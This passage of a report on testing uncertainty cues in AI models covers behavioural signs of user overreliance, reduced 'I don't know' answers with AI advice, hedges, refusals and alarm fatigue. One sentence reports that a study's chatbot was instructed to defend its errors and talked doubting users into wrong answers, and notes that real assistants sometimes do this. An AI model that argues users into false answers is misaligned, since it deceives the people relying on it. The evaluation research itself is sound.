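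A designer can use the same method to test a cue on long answers, by planting errors in them and comparing how many remain with and without the cue. The designer would also have to count the correct facts that people dropped, which the scores used by Liu and colleagues leave out.

### Behavioural signs of overreliance

Liu and colleagues also wanted to detect overreliance while people were still working. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. The researchers cut these records into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used a clustering algorithm to group similar stretches, and compared the overreliance scores of the people in each group. Of 54 groups that held up on new data, 18 had clearly high or low scores, and these 18 fell into five patterns.

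| Behaviour | With high overreliance | With low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, in trip planning | Five or six copy or paste actions a minute, often whole paragraphs, without edits | One to three, sometimes followed by edits |
| Starting, in the summary and the trip | Pattern absent | Read the task carefully before relying on the chatbot |
| Consulting the chatbot, in the ranking | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
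| Editing, in the summary | Moved quickly to prominent parts of the page and pasted long blocks | Made small changes in specific places |
| Hesitating, in the ranking | Paused, wrote a follow-up question, then accepted the answer | Pattern absent |

Some of the people who relied most on the chatbot had doubted it and argued with it. One asked for the results, explained why they disagreed and reported that "it convinced me". The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, which real assistants sometimes do as well. An evaluator who counts follow-up questions as checks should therefore record whether each one changed a wrong answer, and count questions put to the same assistant separately from visits to an outside source.

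These patterns are correlations, and each has other possible causes. A 15-minute limit may have led careful people to copy quickly, and a person who knows the subject may need few edits. Some patterns rest on very few people. For example, the link between constant switching to the chatbot and high overreliance comes from seven people. The researchers say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance from behaviour.

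In a cue test, the patterns work best as a supplement to error counts. If a cue reduces unedited copying but just as many planted errors survive, people have changed how they work without catching more mistakes. Liu and colleagues also suggest using the patterns as triggers, such as marking names and numbers for verification when someone repeatedly pastes text. These marks would depend on the user's behaviour rather than the system's confidence, so an evaluator would have to test them separately from low-confidence cues.

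### Questions left unanswered

To reveal answer abandonment, a test has to let participants say "I don't know", and ideally also leave the question or look for the answer elsewhere. The evaluator should count these choices separately for right and wrong assistant answers, since abandoning a wrong answer may be better than accepting it, while abandoning a right one only loses a correct answer.

Interpreting the result requires a comparison group without an assistant. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six hard questions about visual details in films and could always decline. The researchers chose details that a language model would usually get wrong, such as the colour of a team's uniform. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions,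 while people who could ask an AI tool declined 6%. In a replication with prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

Suppose a cue raised the share of declined questions from 6% to 20% in such a test. Users would seem to be giving up compared with those shown plain AI answers, but they would still be answering more often than people working alone. The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues provide the baseline for people working alone, but they did not test any cue, so they don't show whether one would move users back towards that baseline.

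Financial stakes also affected behaviour in one experiment, where some people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and received nothing for declining, with a reminder before every question. Among those with AI, the share of declined questions rose from 2% to 8%, and people asked for advice on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3. An evaluator whose participants lose nothing by guessing may therefore see less checking and fewer declined questions than in serious use.

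Asking people to rate their confidence can change how often they decline to answer. When the researchers asked for a rating after every response, people without AI and without money at stake declined only 17% of questions, and the researchers suspected that the ratings had encouraged guessing. In the next experiment, which had no ratings, the share was 32%. If the evaluator mainly wants to measure how often people decline, confidence questions can wait until the end.

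### Distrust of uncued answers

No experiment discussed here was designed to test directly whether cues make people reject correct answers that have no cue, but the hedge experiment offers indirect evidence. People who never saw a hedge rated their confidence in the assistant's answers at 3.95 out of 5. Among people who sometimes saw hedges, confidence in the unhedged answers was 3.88 if the hedges were in the first person and 3.95 if they were impersonal. Confidence in the hedged answers was lower, at 3.44 and 3.65 respectively, so the hedges seem to have reduced confidence mostly in the answers that contained them.

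Refusals provide another proxy, since a system that refuses withholds a doubtful answer completely. Nahar and colleagues found that people rated definitive answers from systems that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those from a system that always answered. They had thought that refusing might make a system seem more careful and its other answers more credible. People with a strong preference for firm answers judged the refusing systems more negatively overall. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so the users who like refusals least may most need a warning. People may react less strongly to a hedge, which still gives them an answer.

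### Repeated use

The long-term risk is alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are often unfounded. Bo and colleagues raise it as a reason to doubt that their disclaimer would keep working. But they observed people for about ten minutes, and the hedge experiment took about 20, so neither study can show how people respond after seeing many cues.

The refusal study comes closest to showing that frequency matters. Explaining a refusal, for instance by saying that the system had found conflicting information, made people more satisfied when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. The study measured satisfaction within a single session, which is only a weak proxy for whether people stop acting on cues.

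A company could show cues to a random share of its users for several weeks and withhold them from a comparison group. The evaluator would then compare how often people check flagged answers in the first and last weeks, and how many flagged errors they accept. The log should also record what people find when they check. If checking falls and most of the flagged answers proved correct, a stricter threshold for flagging may help more than a brighter highlight.

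### Later use

A cue that reduces accepted errors may still lead people to use the assistant less. The best available evidence is that people who saw first-person hedges reported less desire to use the assistant, but what they report at the end of a paid task may not predict whether they use it later.

A laboratory test can better measure whether distrust has spread by giving participants new questions after the main task, with both the assistant and a search engine available, and recording which they open. In a product, the evaluator can compare how often users with and without cues return and how many questions they ask.

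Lower use of the assistant is sometimes appropriate. A user who sees several justified flags on questions about drug doses, and then starts taking those questions to a pharmacist, has learned that the assistant is unreliable on that topic. The evaluator should therefore compare later use with the assistant's accuracy on each topic. If people also stop asking about topics on which it is almost always right, the cue has spread more distrust than the assistant's errors justify.
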